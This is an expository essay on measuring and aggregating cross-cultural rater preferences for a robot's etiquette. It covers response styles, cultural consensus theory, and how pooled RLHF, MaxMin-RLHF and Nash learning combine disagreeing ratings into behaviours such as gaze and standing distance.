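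Another drawback of very detailed scenes is that the robot may not know the details when it has to act. It can tell that it is in a hospital but probably not that the visitor is a senior judge. A reasonable compromise is to specify whatever the robot can detect, then vary a few other details to see how much they matter.

### Ratings or comparisons

Raters can score each of the robot's options on a scale or choose the better of two. Scores contain more information because they can show that all of the options are acceptable or that none is, while a comparison shows only which one the rater prefers. But people in different places may use the same scale differently.

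A response style is a tendency to answer a certain way regardless of what the question is about. *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* notes, for example, that Americans may be especially inclined to choose the ends of a scale. Another style is acquiescence, or agreeing with whatever the question proposes. *Clusters of cultures*, an article on European surveys, cites evidence that acquiescence is more common in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England, and among older and less educated people. When two countries differ in response style, the gap between their average scores combines a difference in opinion with a difference in habit, as Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) point out in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*.

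Researchers can correct for cultural differences in response style, but the usual correction may also remove real differences in opinion. In *Identifying differences in the experience of (in)authenticity*, a study of people from four cultural regions, culture explained 9% of the variation in extreme answers and 11% of the variation in acquiescence, the tendency to agree. The researchers adjusted each person's score by subtracting the average of all answers in that person's culture and dividing by the culture's standard deviation. This works if the cultures would have the same average without their response styles. That is doubtful for everyday norms, because Swedes may really be more permissive than Ethiopians. The correction would erase that difference. It would be safer to estimate each group's response style from unrelated questions on which there is no reason to expect the groups to differ.

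Comparisons avoid most of the problem, since a habit of scoring everything high or low doesn't affect which option a rater prefers. A developer can also collect scores, derive comparisons from them, and still use the scores to check whether the preferred option was any good. HelpSteer2's raters scored each reply from 1 to 5, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues treated a gap of one point between two replies as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

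Translation can create differences too, because a word such as "polite" may not have an exact equivalent. The standard safeguard is back-translation, in which one person translates the questionnaire, another translates the result back without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the two versions. The developer can also randomly assign bilingual raters to one language or the other. If the two groups' answers differ, the language is affecting the results. Showing raters videos of the robot would also leave less to translate.

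### The reference-group effect

People may also judge themselves by the standards of those around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the reference-group effect. (A Likert scale runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".) In their example, the average man is 5 feet 8 inches tall in one country and 6 feet tall in another. A man of 5 feet 9 in the first country may call himself tall, while a man of 5 feet 11 in the second may call himself short. Comparing their answers would wrongly suggest that the first man is taller. The problem gets worse as the real difference between the countries grows.

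Experts on the cultures involved agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but Heine and colleagues did not find this pattern when people rated their own traits, attitudes and values. The expected differences grew when the researchers changed whom participants compared themselves with. Differences were also larger between cultural groups living in the same country, who had more similar people to compare themselves with, than between people in different countries.

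*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* disputes how common the effect is. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, those in rich countries should not place themselves higher on a scale of social status than those in poor countries. In two large international surveys, they clearly did. The effect therefore doesn't always hide real differences, though it may still shrink them. The finding also may not apply to etiquette, because people see much more evidence about which countries are rich than about how long strangers in other countries look at each other.

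The effect is most damaging to questions like "How direct are you?" or "Do people here make a lot of eye contact?", where "a lot" means a lot by local standards. It does little harm when raters watch a robot look at someone for four seconds and say whether that was too long. They still judge by local standards, but the developer wants to learn those standards. So the question should describe the behaviour in seconds, centimetres or exact words, and ask the rater only to judge it. Heine and colleagues also recommend more objective scales. They cite a study of Chinese and American values in which answers about concrete scenarios matched experts' predictions, while ratings of the values themselves did not.

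### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied why raters disagree in two ordinary preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Three of the researchers then read 50 such pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

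| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
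| Both refuse, but differently | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. Even the last row is only partly about mistakes, because two raters may both notice an error but disagree about how much it matters. Several of the other causes, such as how much to say and how to refuse someone, are close to etiquette.

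However, the researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking the raters, and their own agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also didn't compare raters from different cultures, so a preference for gentler refusals could be personal or cultural. For etiquette, a developer needs to distinguish four sources of disagreement, each of which can be tested for: error, an underspecified scenario, individual differences within a culture, and differences between cultures.

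Asking the same person the same question twice, some days apart and with the options in the opposite order, can show whether raters disagree because their preferences differ or because their own answers vary. For example, raters might choose a warm reply over a brisk one three times in four overall. If every rater has a 75% chance of choosing the warm reply each time, each will repeat their earlier answer 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), and two different raters will agree equally often. If each rater has a fixed preference, two different raters will still agree 62.5% of the time, but every rater will repeat their own answer. Stable differences therefore make people agree with themselves more often than with others.

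An answer far from the majority's may be an error, or it may come from a rater who knows a custom that the others don't. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) give a rater's choice less weight the higher a general reward model scores the other option relative to it, partly because they think a large disagreement is more likely to be a mistake. That may be sensible for noisy data about chatbots, but it could discount the raters who know a custom like taarof, in which the polite answer looks wrong to outsiders. Asking raters the same question again can help catch mistakes without assuming that the majority is right.

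Raters may disagree because the scenario is underspecified. To check, the developer can give some randomly chosen raters a fuller description and see whether they disagree less. Suppose half the raters from one culture approve of a steady gaze "at a formal occasion". If 90% approve when the occasion is a job interview and 10% when it is a funeral, the original question was too vague. The developer needs to measure disagreement within each version, because a change in the approval rate could just mean that the extra detail moved everyone's opinion in the same direction.

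If raters from the same culture still disagree after reading the same detailed scene, and each gives consistent answers when asked again, that is evidence of real individual differences. The next step is to check whether age, gender or a rural upbringing explains them. If so, "culture" was too broad a category, and a narrower one may predict people's answers better.

To test for differences between cultures, the developer compares the gap between two groups with the gap that chance would produce. One way is to shuffle the culture labels among the raters a thousand times and recalculate the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. All of a rater's answers should get the same label in each shuffle, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. With enough raters, even a trivial gap will pass this test, so the developer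 also needs to know how much of the disagreement is cultural.

### How much of the variation is cultural

The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation in ratings that lies between cultures and not between individuals within them. Statisticians measure variation by variance, the square of the standard deviation, because variances from separate sources add up. If σ_b is the standard deviation of the cultures' averages and σ_w is the standard deviation of individuals around their own culture's average, then

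ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

In an invented example, people from several countries report how far away they want a stranger to stand. Country averages have a standard deviation of 17 cm, and individual answers within a country have a standard deviation of 40 cm. The variances are 289 and 1,600, so the intraclass correlation is 289/1,889, or about 0.15.

When a robot has no information about a visitor, its best guess at what they want is the worldwide average. The typical error of that guess is 43.5 cm, the square root of 1,889. Using the average for the visitor's country instead reduces the typical error only to 40 cm, so knowing the country hardly helps predict what one person wants.

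The country still matters. A robot that uses the worldwide average in a country where the average is 17 cm higher will stand too close to most of its visitors. This error doesn't cancel out over many visitors, as individual errors partly do. Conditioning on country corrects it, but handling the remaining 40 cm requires another method, such as watching whether the visitor steps back.

The within-country variance of 1,600 includes error as well as real differences between people. If repeated questions showed that error alone had a standard deviation of 20 cm, the real variance between individuals would be 1,600 − 400 = 1,200, and the intraclass correlation would rise to 289/1,489, or 0.19. Small samples, by contrast, inflate the correlation. With 25 raters per country, chance alone gives each country's average a standard deviation of 8 cm (40/√25), which adds 64 to the apparent variance between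 countries. Analysis of variance, the standard method for splitting variation this way, can correct for this inflation.

The intraclass correlation must also be calculated separately for each question. In the gaze example it is 1 for every option, because everyone within a culture agrees. Real data might show a high value for refusing a taxi fare and a low one for talking on a bus. Distributional reward models give a related measure, the share of variation in scores explained by differences between the options.

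### Testing whether raters share one answer key

Variance alone does not show whether people are giving imperfect versions of the same answer. Cultural consensus theory was designed to answer that question. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) imagined an anthropologist who interviews people about an unfamiliar culture and knows neither the right answers nor which informants to trust. Their method estimates both from how often the informants agree. It assumes that people who know more about a subject agree with each other more, as tennis players do about the rules of tennis compared with people who have never played.

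The method takes in a table with one row per informant and one column per question. A question might ask whether it is true or false that a receptionist should look away while an older visitor is speaking. The theory makes three assumptions:

- Every question has one correct answer for the whole group. Together these answers form the answer key.
- Informants answer independently of each other.
- The questions are equally difficult, so informant i has the same chance D_i of knowing any answer. This chance is the informant's "competence". Anyone who doesn't know guesses among the L possible answers.

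The calculation starts by counting matches. Two informants give the same answer if both know it, or if guessing happens to bring them together. The expected proportion of matches is therefore

M_ij = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j)/L,

which rearranges to

D_i D_j = (L × M_ij − 1)/(L − 1).

In one of the paper's examples, two students gave the same answer to 34 of 40 true-or-false questions. That is a proportion of 0.85, so the product of their competences is about 0.70.

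A single pair of informants gives only the product of their two competences. With three or more informants, there are enough pairs to estimate each person's competence, and factor analysis finds the values that fit best. For these two students, in a group of four, it gave 0.90 and 0.76, whose product is 0.68.

The last step is to work out the answer key, giving more weight to competent informants. Suppose Ana has a competence of 0.8 and Ben has 0.2. Allowing for lucky guesses, Ana will be right on 90% of true-or-false questions and Ben on 60%. If both say "true", there is a 93% probability that the answer is true. If they disagree, there is an 86% probability that Ana is right. This is equivalent to a vote weighted by the logarithm of each person's odds of being right, which is 2.20 for Ana and 0.41 for Ben.

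Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. The method didn't use the correct answers, but its competence estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' real scores, and it got 39 of the 40 answers right. It got one statement wrong, that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, because most of the students believed it. A shared mistake like that matters less for etiquette, because what a group believes is polite largely determines what is polite in that group.

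When informants share an answer key, the method needs few of them. With an average competence of 0.7, nine informants have at least a 95% chance of settling each true-or-false question correctly with 99% confidence. It would therefore be practical to consult people from a small community whom a mass rating project might miss.

#### The eigenvalue ratio

The method can also show when its main assumption, that all informants share one answer key, is wrong. Factor analysis breaks the table of agreement between informants into separate patterns, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. If the assumption holds, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and every informant should have a positive score on the first pattern. For the general-knowledge test, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5.

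Romney and colleagues then used interviews from a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, so they shared an answer key. When 23 people said which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores. The 12 people with positive scores didn't agree with each other either, so they didn't form a culture of their own. People in the town knew the hot-cold distinction well but had no shared rule for applying it, and the same may be true of some etiquette.

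Researchers now commonly require a ratio of at least 3. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* used this guideline with 392 respondents, and *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* applied it first to everyone and then to urban and rural people separately. A developer with raters from several cultures can do the same. If the ratio is low for everyone together but high within each culture, the cultures have different answer keys. If it is also low within a culture, either the scenario is too vague or there is no shared norm to learn.

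But a high ratio for the whole group can be misleading. Suppose 100 raters, all with a competence of 0.7, come from two cultures whose answer keys agree on only half of the true-or-false questions, as they would by chance. If 60 raters come from one culture and 40 from the other, the eigenvalues are 29.4 and 19.6 (ignoring random variation), and the low ratio of 1.5 reveals the split. If 90 come from one culture and 10 from the other, the ratio is 9. The group then passes easily, and the method gives the ten minority raters a competence of zero, although their actual competence is 0.7.

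Two cultures with directly opposed answer keys are even easier to miss. If one answers "true" wherever the other answers "false", a single pattern explains everything and the second eigenvalue is zero, so only the negative scores show that there are two cultures. A developer therefore has to check the sign of each rater's score as well as the eigenvalue ratio.

The original theory also applies only to knowledge that people could share, and Romney and colleagues say that personal preferences need a different model. This is another reason to ask raters what people around them would consider polite.

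#### Later versions

*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a less restrictive version of cultural consensus theory, which accepts continuous answers, such as a distance in centimetres, and allows more than one answer key. Models of this kind can also estimate each person's response bias and the difficulty of each question.

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) used a simpler version for answers on a rating scale. It correlated each pair of respondents' answers, took competence from the first pattern, and averaged the answers, weighted by competence. The formula ignores the sign of a respondent's score, so a person who disagreed with the majority about everything would get as much weight as one who agreed. That makes checking the signs beforehand even more important.

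They applied this to the World Values Survey in ten countries and compared people's answers with those of ten language models prompted to answer for each country. On corruption, the models' consensus matched the human one on at least 80% of questions, but the models agreed with each other more than people did. In the less ethnically diverse countries, the models agreed with each other much less than people did about happiness. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human raters for measuring how much a society disagrees.

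### Two existing datasets: PRISM and PLURAL

Developers may be able to start with existing ratings. PRISM, a dataset Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains people's conversations with language models, many on controversial subjects, and their scores for the models' replies. Researchers can turn these scores into comparisons between replies, and can sort them by country because each score is linked to a survey of the person who gave it.

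PRISM's participants come from 75 countries, but Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that over 40% are from the United States and Britain, over 65% are white, and highly educated people are overrepresented. Oh and colleagues, who wanted to train a reward model for each country, left out the United States and Britain as the majority view and dropped several other countries for lack of participants. That left Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, none of which is in East or South Asia. PRISM is also badly suited to testing whether two people would agree about the same reply, because participants scored replies in their own conversations.

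PLURAL takes the opposite approach, starting from a good sample of people and inventing the comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues used the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from nationally representative samples totaling 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept only questions about what people ought to do or value, such as the importance of family compared with leisure, and discarded those about how the world is or about personal habits. This left 41 of the 59 groups of questions. They then chose 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

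For each person and group of questions, a language model used the person's demographic profile and answers to write five everyday dilemmas, each with one reply the person would supposedly prefer and one they would not. A second step expanded the replies to sound more like a chatbot's. This produced about 500,000 comparisons, all in English.

The researchers checked how much of the survey's variation remained in PLURAL. For five of the countries, a simple classifier identified a person's country 89% of the time from their survey answers and 78% of the time from their PLURAL comparisons, compared with 20% for guessing. Differences between people within each country also remained close to those in the survey. In a separate test, people in India, Brazil and Japan judged replies from models trained on PLURAL to be more typical of their country's values than replies from comparison models. But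 the researchers had chosen the 36 prompts on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the advantage may be smaller in ordinary use.

PLURAL records a language model's predictions of which replies survey respondents would choose. The respondents never saw the dilemmas or the replies. The half a million comparisons represent only 2,000 people, and each country's average depends on 100 of them. Writing more dilemmas for the same 100 people would not make that average more certain.

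PRISM and PLURAL were not made to study manners, but PRISM might help decide how bluntly a chatbot should disagree, and PLURAL might help decide how much deference towards parents it should recommend. But the developer will have to show people the robot and ask them how long it should look at a visitor.

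## What averaging does and when it is safe

The simplest way to deal with raters who disagree is to average their preferences. A developer can average how much raters value each option, count how often each option wins a comparison, or average the behaviour itself, for example by having a robot stand at the mean of everyone's preferred distances. These methods can give very different results. Developers who pool everyone's comparisons are counting wins, though they usually haven't chosen that method deliberately.

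### How pooled training becomes a vote

Pooled training ranks options by Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. With n options, the Borda count of option a is

BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b, and the sum runs over all n options. It includes a compared with itself, which counts as one half.

The proof depends on what the scores look like when training has finished. At the best fit, no small change to any score lowers the penalty. For the Bradley-Terry model, that is true only if every option a satisfies

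Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over the other options c. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually had. Now suppose a won more often than b but did not get a higher score. The model would then predict no more wins for a than for b, which contradicts the equation. So the option with more wins must have the higher score.

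The theorem assumes plenty of data, raters who compare every pair equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score.

In the gaze example, everyone in culture A prefers a steady gaze to brief glances and brief glances to an averted gaze, and everyone in culture B has the opposite order. A steady gaze therefore wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other options, and its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 0.567. Brief glances win 40% of the time against a steady gaze and 60% against an averted one, so their Borda count is 0.500.

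| Rule | Steady gaze | Brief glances | Averted gaze | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.40 | Brief glances |
| Borda count (pooled training) | 0.567 | 0.500 | 0.433 | Steady gaze |
| Number of options beaten by majority vote | 2 | 1 | 0 | Steady gaze |
| Value to the worse-off culture | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | Brief glances |

The fitted scores are 0.27 for a steady gaze, 0 for brief glances and −0.27 for an averted gaze. These gaps are small, but the last training step magnifies them. If the robot were equally likely to do each before that step and the drift penalty β were 0.1, the exact solution would have it look steadily at 93% of visitors. With the InstructGPT team's β of 0.02, it would look steadily at practically all of them, although 40% of the raters consider a steady gaze the worst option.

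### Why the Borda winner and the best average differ

Brief glances have the highest average value because both cultures like them nearly as much as their favourite. Pooling loses this information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda count also averages over raters, but uses an option's position in each rater's ranking instead of the value the rater gives it. Culture A values brief glances at 0.8 and culture B at 0.7, but both rank them in the middle, so each culture contributes 0.5. Each would still contribute 0.5 if its people could barely tolerate brief glances but ranked them in the same place.

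Under Borda count, the result is very sensitive to who the raters are. A steady gaze wins whenever culture A supplies more than half of the raters, and an averted gaze wins whenever culture B does. If the developer hired a few more people from culture B, the robot could switch from staring at everyone to looking away from everyone, without ever using the brief glances that suit both cultures. Yet brief glances have the highest average value as long as culture A supplies between 27% and 78% of raters.

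Ignoring how strongly people feel is sometimes an advantage, because it keeps a few people with extreme preferences from deciding how a system treats everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that letting them decide could be dangerous. But in their college-admissions example, students who need information about the Pell Grant lose a great deal so that other students can avoid a slight inconvenience.

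Borda count isn't majority rule either, since it depends on which options the raters see. Suppose the developer adds a fourth option, looking at the visitor's name badge. Both cultures like it less than brief glances, but culture A prefers it to an averted gaze and culture B prefers it to a steady gaze. A steady gaze still beats every other option by 60% to 40%, so its Borda count is 0.575. Brief glances win every comparison with the badge, which raises their count to 0.625 and puts them first. The robot therefore switches from a steady gaze to brief glances because the badge was added, even though neither culture ranks the badge first.

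A developer who wants a different rule may not need different data. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model to predict what share of raters prefer one option to another, then decide how to turn those shares into a choice. This works for some majority-based rules, including the Copeland rule, which counts how many other options each option beats. Other rules, such as counting only first choices, need each rater's full ranking.

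### When pooling gives the right average

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooling ranks options by their average value if individual raters' differences from each option's average meet three conditions. The differences must be independent from one option to the next and follow the same distribution for every option, and that distribution must not be too unusual. Ordinary rating errors might meet these conditions. If everyone has the same underlying preferences but misjudges each option by a random amount, pooling cancels out the errors and is the right method to use.

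Cultural disagreement rarely fits the assumption that values for different options vary independently and by similar amounts. In the gaze example, values for brief glances are all within 0.06 of their average, while values for a steady gaze are up to 0.6 away from theirs. The values also aren't independent, because anyone who likes a steady gaze dislikes an averted one. A norm about which cultures disagree will usually have some options that divide people and others that don't, and in those cases Borda count and average value can rank the options differently.

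No way of processing the comparisons can always fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it with two options, a and b. Everyone values a at 0. In one population, half the raters value b at 3 and half at −1, so b is better, with an average of 1. In another, half value b at 1 and half at −3, so b is worse, with an average of −1. Half the raters choose b in both populations, so any method that uses only their choices must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one.

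The gaze example has the same problem. If culture A valued brief glances at 0.1 instead of 0.8, brief glances would still be A's second choice, and every rater would answer every comparison as before. But the average value of brief glances would fall from 0.76 to 0.34, making a steady gaze the better option. This switch happens when A's value falls below 0.53, and we can't tell from the raters' comparisons whether it has, however many we collect.

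If raters score how much they value each option and the developer fits a model to those scores by least squares (minimising the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores), the model's predictions converge on the average value. This replaces one problem with another, because the average then depends on each culture's response style.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Some researchers think average value is the wrong goal, since an option can have a high average and still treat one group badly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) borrow social choice theory's egalitarian rule, which judges an outcome by how well it serves whoever does worst. In the gaze example, a steady gaze is worth 0 to culture B and an averted gaze is worth 0 to culture A. Brief glances are worth at least 0.7 to everyone, so the rule selects them.

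MaxMin-RLHF requires a record of which answers came from the same person, but not of the raters' cultures. The developer chooses a number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the assistant in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest score and adjusting the assistant to raise that score.

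The researchers first measured how much pooling raters lowers a reward model's accuracy for a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes and trained one model on everyone's choices. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. This fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than chance, when it was ten times as large. Most of the drop had occurred by the two-to-one split, which is not far from the 60:40 split in the gaze example.

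They then compared each trained assistant with the starting model, with GPT-4 as the judge. After pooled training at ten to one, the majority's judge preferred the new assistant 55% of the time and the minority's judge 45%. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 57.5% and 60%. The test used only 50 prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The simulated raters were also unusually easy to sort, since the algorithm had put every one in the right group after four rounds. Groups of real people found this way may not match cultures at all.

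The worst-group rule has a deeper problem with comparison data. Bradley-Terry scores are only relative, so we can't tell from the data whether one group is worse off than another. If we add 1 to all of culture B's values in the gaze example, a steady gaze is worth 1 to both cultures and brief glances are worth 0.8 to culture A. The rule then picks the steady gaze, although nobody's preferences have changed.

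A developer therefore has to choose a common starting point. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures how much better or worse off each person is than if the system chose between the options at random. By that measure, a steady gaze leaves culture B worse off by 0.57, and an averted gaze leaves culture A worse off by 0.60. Only brief glances benefit both, by 0.20 for A and 0.13 for B.

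Wojtowicz and colleagues also suggest a less extreme rule, which maximises average value but forbids any result that leaves someone below a chosen floor. They tested it on 2,387 people's choices between chatbot replies. Pooled training and maximising the average each left some of these people worse off than random choice would have. Adding a floor protected them but lowered the average, and the loss grew as the floor rose. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

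*MPO* (2025) relates the worst-group rule to weighted averaging of several reward models. The rule amounts to using the least favourable group weights, so a tiny group can receive all of the weight. That may be right if the group would be humiliated and everyone else mildly inconvenienced, but it is harder to justify if the algorithm has mistaken a few careless raters for a cultural group.

### Distortion and Nash learning

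Pooling will sometimes miss the option with the highest average value, and a developer needs to know how much value this could lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, a term from social choice theory. Distortion is the highest achievable average value divided by the average value a method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of what was possible. For the gaze example alone, the ratio is 0.76/0.60, or 1.27.

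If raters always choose the option they prefer, even slightly, the Borda rule has infinite distortion. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that each person chooses probabilistically. Values run from 0 to 1, and a person with values u prefers x to y with probability

σ(s × (u(x) − u(y))),

where s sets how reliably people choose what they value more. This is the Bradley-Terry model, but applied to each person separately instead of to the whole pool. Someone who hardly cares will choose almost at random, and someone who cares a lot will nearly always choose the same way. Comparisons then contain some information about strength of feeling.

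The assumption matters a lot. Suppose people choose the worst possible option over the best one only 1% of the time, which makes s about 4.6. In the gaze example, raters from culture A would then choose a steady gaze over brief glances only 71% of the time, because they like both. Raters from culture B would choose brief glances 96% of the time. Overall, brief glances would win 56% of these comparisons and have the highest Borda count, 0.57. Culture A's raters would be inconsistent enough for pooled training to find the better option.

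But hesitation is an imperfect measure of how much people care. A person with the strongest possible preference chooses their favourite 99% of the time, 49 percentage points above chance, while someone with a preference one tenth as strong chooses theirs 61% of the time, 11 points above chance. The first person cares ten times as much but moves the result only about four times as much.

Gölz and colleagues use this to show that some distortion is unavoidable. They imagine a small minority who care intensely about one option and a large majority who very slightly prefer all the others. With the right group sizes, every comparison comes out at 50%, so no method can identify the option that the minority need. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

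D = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

When s is 4.6, D is about 2.34, so even with unlimited data the best possible guarantee is about 43% of the achievable average.

Nash learning from human feedback meets this limit exactly. It treats the choice as a game instead of scoring the options. Two players each propose an option, and the player whose option more raters prefer wins by the size of the margin. Training looks for a strategy that no other strategy beats on average. If one option beats every other by majority vote, the strategy is always to choose it. If preferences form a cycle, so that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the strategy is to choose among them at random.

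RLHF does worse. If nothing limits how far training can move the assistant from its starting point, the distortion is always more than D and at most D², which is about 5.5 in this example. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially as s increases if raters mostly compare options with one very common alternative that the assistant almost never produces. The reward model then fits those comparisons well and comparisons among the other options badly, but the assistant has to choose among those other options. If the developer also selects pairs so that certain options tend to appear together, the distortion has no upper limit.

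These are worst cases, and results on ordinary data will usually be better. They are still a reason to have raters compare the behaviours the robot is likely to choose between, and to draw the pairs at random.

Nash learning does not always resolve cultural disagreement, however. If the raters in the gaze example always choose their favourite, it picks the steady gaze, just as pooling does. Raters may often be this consistent about etiquette. People can be completely certain which of two forms is correct without caring much about it, and their consistency then makes a mild preference look strong. Repeating questions to the same raters shows how often they hesitate, but the developer needs their scores or explanations to learn whether hesitation is related to how much they care.

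### Raters who exaggerate

The rule for combining ratings also affects which answers raters have reason to give. In the gaze example, the robot will use a steady gaze with everyone if all the raters are honest. If culture B's raters all claim to prefer brief glances to an averted gaze, brief glances win every comparison with an averted gaze, their Borda count rises to 0.633, and they beat the steady gaze. By misreporting their first choice, culture B's raters get an option worth 0.7 to them instead of one worth 0. More than half of them would have to misreport for brief glances to win.

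Raters from culture A could respond by claiming to prefer an averted gaze to brief glances. If both groups misreport, the steady gaze wins again. But if only culture A's raters misreport, the averted gaze wins, which is the worst result for them.

In this case culture B's false answers would improve the average outcome. But the ratings would wrongly show that people in culture B like brief glances best, and a developer who later used them to build a robot for culture B alone would give it the wrong gaze behavior.

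Averaging scores instead of comparisons makes exaggeration easier. If raters from culture A score brief glances at 0 instead of 0.8, the average for brief glances falls to 0.28 and the steady gaze wins. One person can also shift the mean of a quantity a lot. If ten people want a robot to stand 100 cm away and an eleventh wants 140 cm, the eleventh can raise the mean to 140 cm by asking for 540 cm. Taking the median (the middle answer) prevents this, because asking for 540 cm has the same effect as asking for 140 cm.

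Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied this problem for reward models. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. They showed that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximises average value is strategyproof. When a method maximises average value, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

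Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method (one that gives raters no incentive to misreport) can do k times worse than the best possible average. This follows from a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed voter or consider only two fixed options. Their own method accepts a small incentive to misreport. It fits a separate reward model for each rater and takes the median of each parameter, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty, so an extreme report has limited influence. The guarantee requires plenty of varied data from every rater and the freedom to adjust each feature of the system's behaviour independently, which a real robot may not have.

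Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about pooled training because they assume that the system reproduces the raters' split instead of maximising the score. For choices between two options, such a system has the same expected effect on each person as picking a rater at random and doing what that rater would choose. If raters always choose what they prefer, nobody can gain by lying, since a vote can only make the option it supports more likely. Raters again have a reason to lie when training pushes the system towards the single highest score.

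People paid by the hour to rate someone else's robot have little reason to plan any of this. The risk is greater when a developer asks the public for feedback and some groups care about whose customs the robot adopts.

### Distances and other quantities

With a quantity such as distance, a developer can average the values people want the robot to use instead of their ratings of a list of options. Whether the mean is a good choice depends on how the harm grows with the size of the error. The mean minimises the average squared error, so it suits cases in which being 20 cm off is four times as bad as being 10 cm off. If it is only twice as bad, and errors in either direction matter equally, the median is best.

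Standing too close to someone and standing too far away are probably not equally bad. Suppose each centimetre too close does four times as much harm as each centimetre too far. Moving the robot back one centimetre then adds 1 unit of harm for each person who already finds it too far away and prevents 4 units for each person who finds it too close. Moving it back reduces total harm until the people who find it too far away outnumber the others by four to one. The best distance is therefore the 80th percentile of preferred distances, where 80% of people would like the robot to stand closer. In general, if each centimetre does c units of harm when too close and f units when too far, the best distance is the c/(c + f) quantile.

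For illustration, take the mean as 135 cm, the overall figure that Sorokowska and colleagues give for strangers, and the standard deviation as 43.5 cm, from the earlier invented example. If preferences follow a bell curve, the 80th percentile is about 172 cm. At 135 cm the robot would be too close for half of the visitors, and at 172 cm for a fifth of them. Moving from 135 cm to 172 cm lowers the average loss by about 30%. The extra 37 cm is needed only because preferences vary. If everyone wanted 135 cm, the robot should stand at 135 cm, however much worse it was to be too close than too far.

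The ratio of four to one is invented, but Welsch, von Castell and Hecht (2019) measured a similar one in *The anisotropy of personal space*. They placed 24 students in Mainz at 15 distances from a young woman, between 40 and 250 cm. The students imagined asking her for directions in an unfamiliar city and rated their discomfort on a scale up to 100. Discomfort rose by 1.35 points for every centimetre too close and by 0.46 for every centimetre too far.

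That ratio is just under three to one, which gives the 75th percentile, or about 164 cm in the example. The sample was small and from one country, and the stranger was human, so a developer should repeat the measurement with the robot in each place where it will work. Cultures could differ in how much they mind an error as well as in the distance they prefer.

The data on 42 countries record the closest distance people would tolerate, which may not be the distance they like best. The study also helps with this problem, because the two distances were nearly identical for the students in Mainz, both averaging 88 cm.

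An average can also show a tolerance that no individual has. In the study by Welsch and colleagues, each student's discomfort ratings rose as soon as the woman was closer or farther than that student preferred. The averaged ratings, however, stayed low from about 85 to 100 cm, only because students preferred different distances. A developer who looked at the average curve would think that any distance in that range suits everyone.

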